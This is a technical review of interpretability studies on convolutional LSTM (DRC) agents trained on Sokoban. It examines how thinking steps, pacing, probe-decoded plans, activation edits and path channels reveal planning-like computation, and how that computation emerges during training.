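| DRC(1,9) | 45 | 45 | 54 |

DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) all get 45 extra module applications. Bush and colleagues' DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), each trained for 100 million time steps, gained 5.3 and 0.8 points respectively on medium levels. If only the amount of computation mattered, the gains should have been about the same. The result for DRC(1,1) also suggests that other factors matter, since it gained about as much as DRC(3,3) with a ninth of the module applications per thinking step.

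The 0.8 points are weak evidence that DRC(1,9) benefits at all. Bush and colleagues do not state how many levels this comparison used. If it was 1,000, as in their other tests on medium levels, the gain amounts to eight levels. How far chance could produce such a result depends on how many levels changed in either direction. With b levels gained and c lost out of n, the standard error of the net gain is roughly

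√(b + c) / n

In the six-step test of DRC(3,3), 9.1% of levels switched between solved and unsolved. If the same share switched here, the standard error would be √91 / 1,000, or about 0.95 points, and a 95% interval would run from −1.1 to 2.7 points. If only 4% switched, the interval would run from −0.4 to 2.0 and still include zero. The figure might also count newly solved levels without subtracting those the agent stopped solving, as Bush and colleagues did in a related test. By that count, DRC(3,3) would have gained 6.9 points instead of 4.6.

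Sampling error of this size can't explain the whole difference between 0.8 and 5.3, so these two agents probably do differ. But there is only one of each, and testing them on more levels would not show how much the effect varies between training runs. They also differed in skill, with DRC(9,1) solving about nine percentage points more of the unfiltered levels. Comparing either with the 4.7 points for DRC(3,3) is harder still, because that agent had trained for twenty times as long and the size of the effect changes during training.

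If the difference is real, one explanation is that before its first move, DRC(1,9) already does much of the computation that other agents need thinking steps for. It runs nine ticks on the opening board, while DRC(9,1) runs one. The early layers of DRC(9,1) cannot use the later layers' output until the next time step, so even one thinking step gives them new information.

Another possibility is that five thinking steps are too many for DRC(1,9). With five, it runs for 54 ticks before its first move, whereas DRC(3,3) did best with six thinking steps, or 21 ticks. A test with one or two thinking steps might show a larger gain for DRC(1,9), but Bush and colleagues report a result only for five.

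DRC(1,1) also has a single layer but benefits from extra thinking steps, so having one layer does not by itself seem to explain why DRC(1,9) does not benefit. The plan in DRC(1,9) still improves during these steps, as measured by probes, but the improvement may be in parts of the plan that do not determine whether the agent solves the level.

### Fewer hasty pushes

Thinking steps seem to help mainly by changing what the agent does first. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when DRC(3,3) got its first, second, third and fourth box onto a target. Averaged over all levels, the agent placed every box sooner with thinking steps. But on the levels it solved with six thinking steps but not without any, it placed the first three boxes later when it had those steps. Without them, it quickly pushed the easy boxes onto targets, which made the level unsolvable.

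The agent placed the fourth box sooner on these levels, but that figure is harder to interpret because the agent never finished these levels without thinking steps, and the averages leave out boxes it did not place.

In the level described earlier, where the agent nudged one box to the right and then blocked another, six thinking steps were enough for the agent to make the pushes in the right order. DRC(1,1) is also slower to place its first boxes with extra thinking steps, so an agent does not need several layers or ticks to benefit in this way.

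Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that acting hastily may increase reward in training, because every step carries a penalty. Their published returns allow a rough check. Over training, DRC(3,3)'s average return on medium levels rose in step with its solve rate, at a rate implying that solving a level yields about 19 points more than failing it. Waiting six steps loses 0.6 points. On the unfiltered levels, the agent fails only 0.7% of the time, so preventing every failure would gain about 0.007 × 19 = 0.13 points per level. On medium levels, solving another 4.6% of levels would gain about 0.9 points per level.

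By this estimate, waiting at the start of every level would reduce reward on the levels the agent trained on, unless it also saved several moves later. It would increase reward on medium levels, at least before discounting. Discounting makes waiting less worthwhile, since a six-step delay multiplies every later reward by 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. This may be why Bush and colleagues' agents also gain from forced waiting, even though they can choose to stand still and lose only 0.01 per step.

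Extra thinking time helps DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) solve different kinds of levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues sorted the medium levels by the number of thinking steps at which an agent first solved them, and used A* to find the length of each level's shortest solution. Levels that took DRC(3,3) more thinking steps had longer solutions on average, but for DRC(1,1) the average length did not change. DRC(1,1) seems to use extra time to avoid mistakes on levels already within its range, while DRC(3,3) also solves longer ones.

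Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that DRC(1,1) has a limited capacity for planning. Too little computation could also explain the result, because 16 thinking steps give DRC(1,1) only 17 module applications before its first move, fewer than DRC(3,3) has after one thinking step. A test to separate the two explanations would have to give DRC(1,1) 63 module applications before its first move, as many as DRC(3,3) has with six thinking steps. Even then, DRC(1,1) would have only one set of kernels for the work that DRC(3,3) divides among three.

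### The corridor levels

Bush and colleagues' Cutoff levels show most clearly how extra thinking time can prevent a hasty push. In these levels, pushing the nearest box onto its target blocks the player from entering a corridor with another box at the far end.

Bush and colleagues made the 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Their DRC(3,3) agent solved none of the levels when it had to move immediately, but it solved the great majority when it had a few thinking steps first.

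A separate set of levels had corridors of different lengths, with 80 levels for each length. The longer the corridor, the more thinking steps DRC(3,3) needed to solve at least half of the levels.

| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed to solve half |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Every four additional squares of corridor required another thinking step, which is three ticks or nine module applications. Information can travel up to nine squares in that time, so the agent processed the corridor at less than half the maximum speed. This estimate is coarse because the agent can only take whole thinking steps.

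This pattern is also much more consistent with a recurrent network extending its route one stretch at a time than with thinking steps only giving it time to reach its normal working state. Such a warm-up should take equally long in front of a short corridor and a long one.

Bush and colleagues used probes to track how the planned route developed. At first, the decoded plan has the player step straight into the nearby box and push it onto the target. During the thinking steps, a path for the player extends backwards from the far end of the corridor. When this path reaches the entrance, it crosses the square that the first push would block, and the plan changes to pushing the box aside.

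Bush and colleagues could produce the same result without giving the agent extra time. In one intervention, they edited the cell state at the corridor's entrance by adding the probe's weights for the player stepping onto that square in the direction leading into the corridor. In another, they added the weights for pushing the first box out of the way, repeating the edit at every tick until the agent moved the box. Both kinds of edit let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed, although how well each worked depended on the layer.

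The first intervention is more informative because it adds only the information that the player will need the entrance, not what to do with the box, and the agent then leaves the entrance open. This suggests that the agent could already avoid the trap but lacked one piece of information, which the thinking steps would have given it time to compute.

Bush and colleagues designed these levels so that a hasty first push leads to failure, so the rise from solving none to solving a large majority is weak evidence of how much extra thinking steps help on ordinary puzzles. They tested only DRC(3,3) on these levels. Running DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) on the levels with different corridor lengths would compare layers and ticks better than the solve rates on medium levels do, because it would show how far each agent's plan advances per thinking step.

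### Pacing

Agents also take extra time without being forced to. DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing. In one level, the agent walked back and forth across the board several times before its first push. When given six thinking steps at the start, it went straight to the first box and then played the same solution.

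The agent paced in a cycle 13,702 times on the medium levels. If it paces to gain time for planning, it should do so mostly at the start of a level, when its plan is least complete and a wrong push can do the most damage. Most cycles did begin within the first five steps. The agent should also pace less if it has already had time to think. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles in DRC(3,3), and extra thinking steps removed about 60% in DRC(1,1).

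In another test, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues held the agent still whenever it was about to walk a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more, which is as long as the median solution to an unfiltered training level. In 82% of cases, it started no new cycle during a period as long as the replaced cycle. The walking itself therefore seems to matter little. This test alone does not show that the agent needed the time, because the agent never skipped a cycle without waiting.

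Changes in the agent's plan give some evidence that it uses cycles as extra thinking steps. On hard levels, a probe for future box pushes had an F1 score of 51% at the start of cycles, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not in a cycle. So the agent tends to start cycles when its plan is poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them, though part of that difference may be because a poor plan has more room to improve.

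Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested how the penalty for standing still affects waiting. Their original agent had no action for standing still, so they trained new versions of DRC(3,3) that did, for 800 million time steps each. They kept the penalty for a move at 0.1 and set the penalty for standing still between 0.05 and 0.1. The lower this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in cycles stayed roughly constant. This consistent exchange suggests that the cycles were not mistakes. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe performance as similar across these agents, but the solve rate on medium levels ranged from about 70% down to 60%, so the change did affect performance.

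"Purposeful" here means that training favours pacing because it gives the agent useful time, not necessarily that the agent makes a separate decision to pace. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether DRC(3,3) was in a cycle, but its F1 score was only 31%, compared with 13% for always predicting a cycle. The agent may simply pace when no push has enough support yet.

Some cycles are probably accidents. A quarter of the early cycles in DRC(3,3) remained after six thinking steps, though six steps may have been too few in some of those levels. In a test level with two equally good paths to a box, the agent took three steps along one, turned back, and took the other. It had nothing to gain from the delay and seems to have switched between two equally strong plans. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable. Garriga-Alonso and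 colleagues left these cycles out of the experiment on standing still.

The larger share of cycles remaining in DRC(1,1), about 40%, could mean that more of its cycles are accidental, which is how Garriga-Alonso and colleagues interpret it. But pacing also gives that agent less computation for the same penalty. The shortest cycle, one step away and one step back, reduces the score by 0.2 points in either network, but it allows 18 module applications in DRC(3,3) and only two in DRC(1,1). The same number of thinking steps likewise provides less computation in DRC(1,1), so more of its purposeful cycles might remain.

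An agent that already takes extra time on difficult levels has less to gain when researchers force it to wait. A small planning effect can therefore mean either that an agent makes little use of extra time or that it already takes the time it needs. Counting the cycles and voluntary pauses of DRC(1,9), which gains 0.8 points, would help distinguish these explanations, but Bush and colleagues do not report such a count.

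## Where the plan is held across layers and ticks

Thinking steps can help only if a network keeps its intermediate results from one tick to the next. Researchers have used probes and interventions to look for these results. In DRC(3,3), all three layers contain a map of the routes along which the agent will push the boxes. Other agents have similar maps, but some represent them clearly in only a few layers or represent distant pushes less accurately.

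### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level before labelling the earlier positions.

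The simplest probe takes one square at a time as input. A layer's cell state has 32 numbers at each square, and the probe has 32 weights for each of the five answers, or 160 in total. It uses the same weights on every square, so it has little capacity to memorise routes. If it outputs "right" on three squares in a row and "up" on the fourth, the layer contains a route with a turn in it.

Most squares never have a box pushed off them, which makes "never" an easy guess. A probe given only the raw contents of each square had an F1 score of 96% for "never" but zero for three of the four push directions. Macro F1 corrects for this by giving all five answers equal weight. Averaging the published scores gives a macro F1 of about 25% for the raw-board probe and between 87% and 93% for the probes on DRC(3,3)'s three layers.

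A wider probe, which also used activations from the eight surrounding squares, scored about seven points higher in layers 1 and 3 and one point higher in layer 2. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network stores the plan for a square mostly at that square. The gain may come partly from activations that are slightly offset from the squares they represent. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels in their own DRC(3,3) were shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

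The plan does not seem to be a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's move one to ten time steps ahead, but these did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. A map of directions shows where each box will go but often does not show which box the agent will push first.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on the combined hidden and cell states of all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. On hard levels, the box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and it predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The player probe scored 72.3%. It predicted which direction the player would leave a square, which Bush and colleagues found harder to read than the direction of arrival.

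### How the plan changes over 15 ticks

With five thinking steps, DRC(3,3) runs for 15 ticks before it can move. Bush and colleagues read the map after each tick in 1,000 levels and compared it with what the agent then did. The match improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the boxes and the player.

The researchers had trained the probes only on the last tick of each time step, so a low score at an earlier tick could mean that the network was storing the plan in a slightly different form. This should not affect comparisons between time steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that accuracy rose and the routes grew longer with additional thinking steps.

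The early maps contain mistakes, more often in the player's path than in the boxes' routes. Most of the mistakes in the player's path are in the steps between pushes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first works out where the boxes should go, then how the player will reach them.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these maps, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights to the cell state, as they did on the corridor levels. If g is the cell state at a square and w_k is the list of weights for answer k, the edited state is

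g′ = g + w_k

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The edit marked the short route "never" and added a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated each test with random weights of similar size.

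| DRC(3,3) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 for box pushes (calculated) | 86.8% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| Macro F1 for player moves (calculated) | 80.2% | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Box takes the long route after the edit | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box takes it after a random edit | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |
| Player takes the long path after the edit | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player takes it after a random edit | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |

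The agent uses the maps in all three layers, since editing them works better than random edits in each layer. The box map is easiest for a probe to read in layer 2, but edits to it work best in layer 3. A high probe score therefore doesn't show which layer most influences what the agent does.

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set of random weights to another. Disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent along the other one. The box results in layer 1 are the least convincing, because the real edits were only 25 points better than the random ones.

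Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on hard Boxoban levels, which nobody had designed around a choice of two routes. Their method makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α. For probe weights p, it is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) max(0, α − h·p)

If the score h·p is 4 and α is 30, the edit raises that score by 26. If the score is already 30 or more, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

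Edits to a box's direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended 49.3% of the time. The agent seemed to resist edits that would have trapped a box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious trap. That figure was 82.5%, which is not by itself evidence that the agent avoids traps, because three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance, would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

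Edits to the player's direction succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% with three attempts. This looks like the opposite of Bush and colleagues' results, in which player edits worked better than box edits. The choice of levels probably explains much of the difference. In the purpose-built levels, the player was walking to the boxes when it had to choose a path. On ordinary levels, many of its moves are pushes, which the box map determines. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the player's part of the plan affects the next move only when the player is not pushing a box.

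### Plans in other configurations

Bush and colleagues ran the same tests on one DRC(1,9) and one DRC(9,1). The single layer of DRC(1,9) holds both maps, which improve over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps. Edits to the player's path were very successful, and edits to the box's route were less successful but still clearly better than random edits. So one set of weights, used repeatedly, is enough to build a plan.

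That makes the weaker play of DRC(1,9) harder to explain. It may have too few hidden-state channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels in a DRC(3,3) store routes, whereas DRC(1,9) has 32 channels for the routes, the next move and everything else. Training a DRC(1,9) with three times as many channels would test this explanation.

In DRC(9,1), probes clearly decode the boxes' routes only in layers 6, 7 and 8, and the player's path only in layers 8 and 9. The earlier layers might prepare information for the plan, or hold the plan in a form that a simple probe cannot decode. Each layer runs once per move, so five thinking steps allow only five more rounds of improvement to the plan. This may be why DRC(9,1) took more moves than the other agents to form a plan.

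Box edits in DRC(9,1) worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was somewhat more accurate in layer 8. Player edits worked better in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that layer 6 alters the boxes' routes and that the last layers compute how the player should carry them out. But the edits had to be four times as strong as in DRC(3,3), so they are more likely to have disturbed other computations too.

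DRC(1,1) also holds a plan, but probes decode it less accurately, especially for pushes far in the future. Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 score of 72.3% for its box probe in the text but 60% in a figure caption, which compares it with 84% for DRC(3,3). They don't explain the discrepancy. The 72.3% matches the score of DRC(3,3)'s player probe, so it could be a copying error, but the two scores might also come from different measurements.

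Both scores are well below that of DRC(3,3), though part of the gap may come from the probes. A probe on DRC(1,1) uses one layer at each square, while the probe on DRC(3,3) uses three. Using more layers can raise a probe's score considerably, as it did for a ResNet, where a probe on all nine blocks scored 84.5% and the best probe on a single layer scored 63.9%.

The ResNet's 84.5% also doesn't show that it plans as well as DRC(3,3). Its probe had 1,024 inputs per square, compared with 192 for DRC(3,3), and was tested on medium levels rather than hard ones. The score measures how well the probe predicts the network's behavior, even when that behavior fails to solve the level.

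In this ResNet, the plan improved through the early layers but not from one move to the next, as expected for a network without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested DRC(1,1) and the ResNet only with probes, so their results do not show whether either network uses the plan it contains.

Bush and colleagues tested this in a larger ResNet, with 24 blocks of 32 channels. Its box map became more accurate until about block 10, and its player map until about block 16. Each then became harder to read, perhaps because the remaining blocks mainly compute the next move. Edits to either map were very successful in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later blocks. This may be because later blocks can build on an early edit, while an edit near the end leaves fewer blocks to adjust the rest of the plan.

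In four example levels, this ResNet had a working plan by block 10 in two and not in the others.

DRC(9,1) and the larger ResNet both determine the boxes' routes in earlier layers than the player's path. This order suits Sokoban, because the side the player must push from depends on where the box is going. Networks with several layers can use different weights for the boxes' routes and the player's path, but DRC(1,9) has only one layer and must use the same kernels for both.

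### Path channels

A probe combines many activations, so it shows that information is present but not how the network computes it. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read much of DRC(3,3)'s plan from individual channels. They inspected all 96 hidden-state channels and called 59 of them path channels. A box-right channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The channels in their published list are divided by layer as follows.

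| What the channels represent | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement in one direction | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Player movement in one direction | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Movement in several directions | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| The next move | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the player | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| No clear meaning | 11 | 8 | 2 |

The first three rows are the path channels. Every layer contains box routes, but layer 1 has the most channels for a single box direction, layer 2 has the most for the player, and only layer 3 has channels for the next move. These counts don't measure importance, since one channel can matter more than several others.

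To check the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous time step, then let the network recompute those channels from the board and the remaining memory. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

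Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than editing through probes. Edits to box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe, and edits to player channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7%. All four figures count an edit as successful if any alternative move works. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely happen to be active at the same time as the plan.

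### How DRC(3,3) builds a route

Suppose a row of floor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 5, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version of the process, the encoder's input first activates a box-right channel at squares 1 and 4, the two ends of the route.

Plan extension kernels, which are convolution kernels between path channels, then lengthen both ends by copying activation from a square to its neighbour. A box pushed right from square 1 lands on square 2, where the agent can push it right again, so a forward kernel copies the activation from 1 to 2. To push a box right from square 4, the agent can first push it there from square 3, so a backward kernel copies the activation from 4 to 3, and the segments meet.

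Leaving out the gates, the new strength of the "push right" plan at square x is roughly

R_new(x) ≈ a R(x−1) + b R(x+1) + c T(x) − d S(x) + E(x)

This equation is a simplified sketch of the mechanism and does not appear in the paper. The terms with a and b extend a straight route forwards and backwards. T(x) is activation from nearby segments that run in another direction, which lets the route turn. S(x) is the strength of competing directions at the same square. E(x) comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets but negative where the route should stop.

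The kernels for straight routes are stronger than those for turns, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the kernels from extending a route too far. The network has learned part of a model of the game, because the kernels encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it and which pushes are impossible.

Every layer has plan extension kernels, so a route can grow by up to three squares per tick at each end. In a 20x20 level, the routes reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target after about four ticks, or around two squares per tick. Having several channels for the same direction helps because one layer can pass its part of the route to the next within a tick.

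### Blocked routes and rival routes

The same kernels can also remove a route. In the 20x20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction, continued straight, then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced negative activation, and the kernels carried it back along the route to the junction. This weakened the first branch enough that the other branch grew and connected with the box.

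Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative activations near the wall positive. The network then kept the route and planned to push the box through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which part of a plan had lost more than half its strength next to a negative activation. Reversing the sign prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant pushes and 48.9% of cases in channels for pushes within about ten steps. The second figure is lower partly because negative activations in those channels have other uses.

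The agent chooses between routes through short-term channels for different directions, which suppress each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger direction soon eliminates the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were active at the first tick, and one suppressed the other over the next few time steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

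When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, which does not take part in the competition between directions, so the later push is not suppressed. Once the agent has made the first push, the short-term channel for that direction becomes inactive, and the later push can move from long-term to short-term storage. Four of the seven long-term channels for box movement are in layer 1.

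The network must also turn a box's route into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so one kernel copies the box-down route to a player-down channel one square higher. The player channels also have their own extension kernels, which find paths between pushes. Layer 3 then picks out the move at the player's current square and passes it to the head. After the move, the encoder's input from the new board erases the part of the route the agent just completed.

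To check whether other networks work the same way, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) agents from different random starting weights. An automatic method found similar extension kernels in each, and between 28 and 36 path channels for single directions, compared with 38 in the original. Most of the networks also had the pattern of mutual suppression. The researchers do not report how these channels were divided among the layers, so the division might differ in another DRC(3,3).

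### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues describe this way of building routes as something like a parallel two-way search, and argue that their agent also evaluates the routes. In one level, the first map showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could reach no other target. By the fifth tick, the map showed the other box going to a different target.

In other tests, they changed the board after the agent had begun to plan. When they added a wall across a planned route, the route on the map changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of the five published examples and kept the old route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for improvements. A search that kept comparing routes should have switched every time.

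Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of the return. Probes on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate, while probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The single-square readings did not appear to be values for different routes. These results were part of the evidence for the low-confidence finding in 2024 that the agent does not search.

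They suspected that the whole-layer probes were counting the squares the player was going to step on. Each move subtracts 0.1 points from the return, so the return depends largely on the length of the plan. A network could therefore choose a plan first and estimate its value afterward, without comparing it to the value of an alternative. But a linear probe's failure to find a stored comparison is weak evidence that none exists.

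The 2025 study found rival routes active at the same time, which changes part of this account. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the process as two-way search and compare a route's strength to an estimate of its value. Blocked routes lose strength, which is a simple form of evaluation.

However, activation strength does not measure how good the whole route is. In one experiment, the researchers gave the network two routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route because the straight-line kernels completed it with stronger activation. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter.

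DRC(3,3) therefore only partly meets the 2024 definition of search. It generates competing partial routes and selects among them, but its evaluation is limited. It can reject a route that hits a wall, but nobody has shown that it compares the total returns of two routes that both work. Bush and colleagues seem right about the two-way construction and the rejection of bad routes, while the 2024 finding still holds in the narrower sense that no such comparison is known.

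A Sokoban search program usually keeps track of complete future boards, with the position of every box after each push. The network's path channels instead overlay the routes of all the boxes on one map. This lets the network extend many routes in a single tick, but makes the order of the pushes harder to represent.

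## When planning-like behaviour appears in training, and in which agents

Most of the evidence about plans inside DRC agents comes from DRC(3,3) after training. Smaller agents show some of the same signs. Even DRC(1,1), which has the fewest possible layers and ticks, solves more levels when given thinking steps. DRC(3,3) acquires most of its gain from thinking steps within about 70 million time steps, early in a long training run. Nobody has tracked the other configurations closely enough to show which acquires the behaviour first.

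### Which agents show which signs

Researchers have looked for three signs of planning in these agents: better performance with thinking steps, a plan that probes can decode, and successful interventions on that plan.

| Agent | Gain from thinking steps | Readable plan | Successful intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Yes | Yes, but weaker for distant pushes | Untested |
| DRC(2,2) | No published result | Untested | Untested |
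| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,9) | Very small, possibly none | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes | Yes, in layers 6 to 9 | Yes |
| ResNet with 9 blocks | Impossible to test | Yes | Untested |
| ResNet with 24 blocks | Impossible to test | Yes | Yes |
| Flat LSTM(1,1) | No | Untested | Untested |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | No published result | Untested | Untested |

Guez and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3) gain from thinking steps, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replicated both results in networks they trained themselves. Bush and colleagues reported the results for DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and the larger ResNet, examining one agent of each kind. DRC(2,2) probably gains from thinking steps too, since both a smaller and a larger agent do.

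### The smallest agent

Guez and colleagues point out that a DRC with one layer and one tick, DRC(1,1), is essentially a standard ConvLSTM. It still gains from thinking steps, so an agent can show this behaviour without multiple layers or extra ticks. DRC(1,1) can still compute in stages over successive time steps.

DRC(1,1) does seem to build its plan gradually. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave it thinking steps, the box routes they decoded grew longer and covered more squares. The routes also became better predictions of what the agent went on to do, as they do in DRC(3,3).

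Nobody has edited the plan in DRC(1,1), so it is uncertain whether the agent uses it. DRC(1,9) has the same number of weights, and editing its plan does change its behaviour, but its gain from thinking steps is too small to rely on. DRC(3,3) is the smallest agent in the table with clear evidence of all three signs. The most useful missing result is therefore from an intervention on DRC(1,1).

The number of layers (D) and ticks (N) cannot go below one, so finding an agent too small to plan would mean shrinking something else, such as the 32 channels in each layer. Wiping the agent's memory between moves would not be a fair way to find one, because thinking steps cannot help an agent that forgets them, whatever it computes within a move.

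An agent can gain from thinking steps without being a strong player. DRC(1,1) does gain from them, but it solves fewer medium levels than the nine-block ResNet, which cannot use them. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues attribute this to DRC(1,1) having fewer weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because DRC(3,3) has less than half as many weights as the ResNet and still beats it. DRC(1,1)'s limited computation per move may matter more.

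### What the flat LSTM and the ResNets leave open

The flat LSTM(1,1) also has a memory, but it does not gain from thinking steps. This may be because it lacks the grid.

The flat LSTM also has a much smaller memory and is probably a much weaker player, which complicates the comparison. Even the larger LSTM(3,3) solved only 74% of unfiltered levels, and Guez and colleagues measured the effect of thinking steps on the harder medium levels. An agent that fails nearly every medium level may make too many other mistakes for extra time to help.

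Testing the LSTM on easier levels would reduce this problem, as would comparing it with a DRC(1,1) from early in training, when the two had similar solve rates. If that early DRC(1,1) gained from thinking steps and the LSTM did not, a difference in skill could no longer explain the result.

The ResNets have no memory for thinking steps to build on, so their lack of improvement from these steps is not evidence against planning. A ResNet can improve a plan only within a single move, as the activations pass from block to block.

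Bush and colleagues found an example of this in their 24-block ResNet. In one level, the map in the first block had two boxes going to the leftmost target. One could reach no other target, and later blocks sent the other box elsewhere. DRC(3,3) makes the same kind of correction over several ticks. Editing the ResNet's plan also changed how it played, although the edits had to be four times as strong as in DRC(3,3). An agent can therefore show two of the three signs without recurrence.

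Signs of planning may not be limited to Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays MiniPacman. But MiniPacman also takes place on a grid, which suits a DRC's memory. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an environment without such a layout.

### The first 50 million time steps

To find out when planning appears, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) agent every million time steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes on each checkpoint because the probes predict what the agent will do later in the level, which changes as the agent learns. They also ran each checkpoint on 1,000 medium levels and counted those it solved only when given five thinking steps.

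Checkpoints gained little from thinking steps when their plans were hard to read with the probes, and more when the plans were more readable. This held for both the boxes' routes and the player's path, and in all three layers. The probes' scores rose mostly at the start of training. After 50 million time steps they were still somewhat below the finished agent's scores, so the plan probably kept improving slowly.

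Bush and colleagues also measured how much more accurate the plan became between the first and fifteenth ticks, since a plan can be readable without improving during thinking steps. The ability to improve the plan also appeared early in training. Checkpoints that improved their plans more also solved more additional levels when given thinking steps. This link between changes inside the network and the benefit of extra time is better evidence of planning than readability alone.

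The count includes levels that an agent solved only with thinking steps but does not subtract those it solved only without them, which weakens the result somewhat. Suppose thinking steps changed the agent's moves without improving them. A beginner that fails nearly every medium level would still fail them, so its count would be close to zero. A better player would have many levels that it only just solves or only just fails. Thinking steps would turn some of its failures into successes and about as many successes into failures, but the count would include only the new successes.

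The count could therefore rise during early training without any benefit. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because thinking steps produce a clear net gain in fully trained agents, but it makes it hard to tell when that gain begins. Subtracting the lost levels at each checkpoint would solve this.

### Two billion time steps

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues followed the planning effect through a much longer training run. They subtracted the solve rate without thinking steps from the solve rate with eight, so their measure includes lost levels. Most of the effect was present by 70 million time steps, or 3.5% of the way through training. It grew until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The first version of the study describes the effect on hard levels as still growing, but it did not fade there in either version.

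The planning effect appears early in the run, but so does much of the agent's skill. The original DRC(3,3) solved 93% of unfiltered levels after only 50 million time steps. The planning effect therefore develops while the agent is learning to solve most ordinary levels, and the curves don't show that it comes first.

The two groups' timings are also only roughly comparable, because their learning rates fell at different speeds. Bush and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero over 250 million time steps, while Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reduced it to a hundredth of its starting value over two billion. After 50 million steps, the first agent was 20% of the way through its schedule and the second was 2.5% of the way through.

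Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tentatively suggest that the planning effect declines on medium levels because the agent's rules of thumb improve, so it needs extra thinking time on fewer levels. The agent may also get better at pacing when it needs that time, so forced waiting would help less. Counting how often the agent paces at each checkpoint would test this, because pacing should become more common as the planning effect shrinks on medium levels that need extra time.

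A simpler explanation is that there were fewer failures left to fix. The agent failed 52% of medium levels after 100 million time steps and 23% after two billion. At the end of training, six thinking steps produced a net gain equal to about a fifth of its failures:

4.64 / 23.4 ≈ 0.20

If thinking steps had fixed the same share of failed levels after 100 million time steps, they would have added about ten points instead of fewer than five. The planning effect would have halved without any change in how well the agent used the extra time. This would also help explain why the effect lasted on hard levels, since the finished agent solved only 42.8% of them and still had many failures to fix. Plotting the gain as a share of failed levels would show how much of the decline is left to explain.

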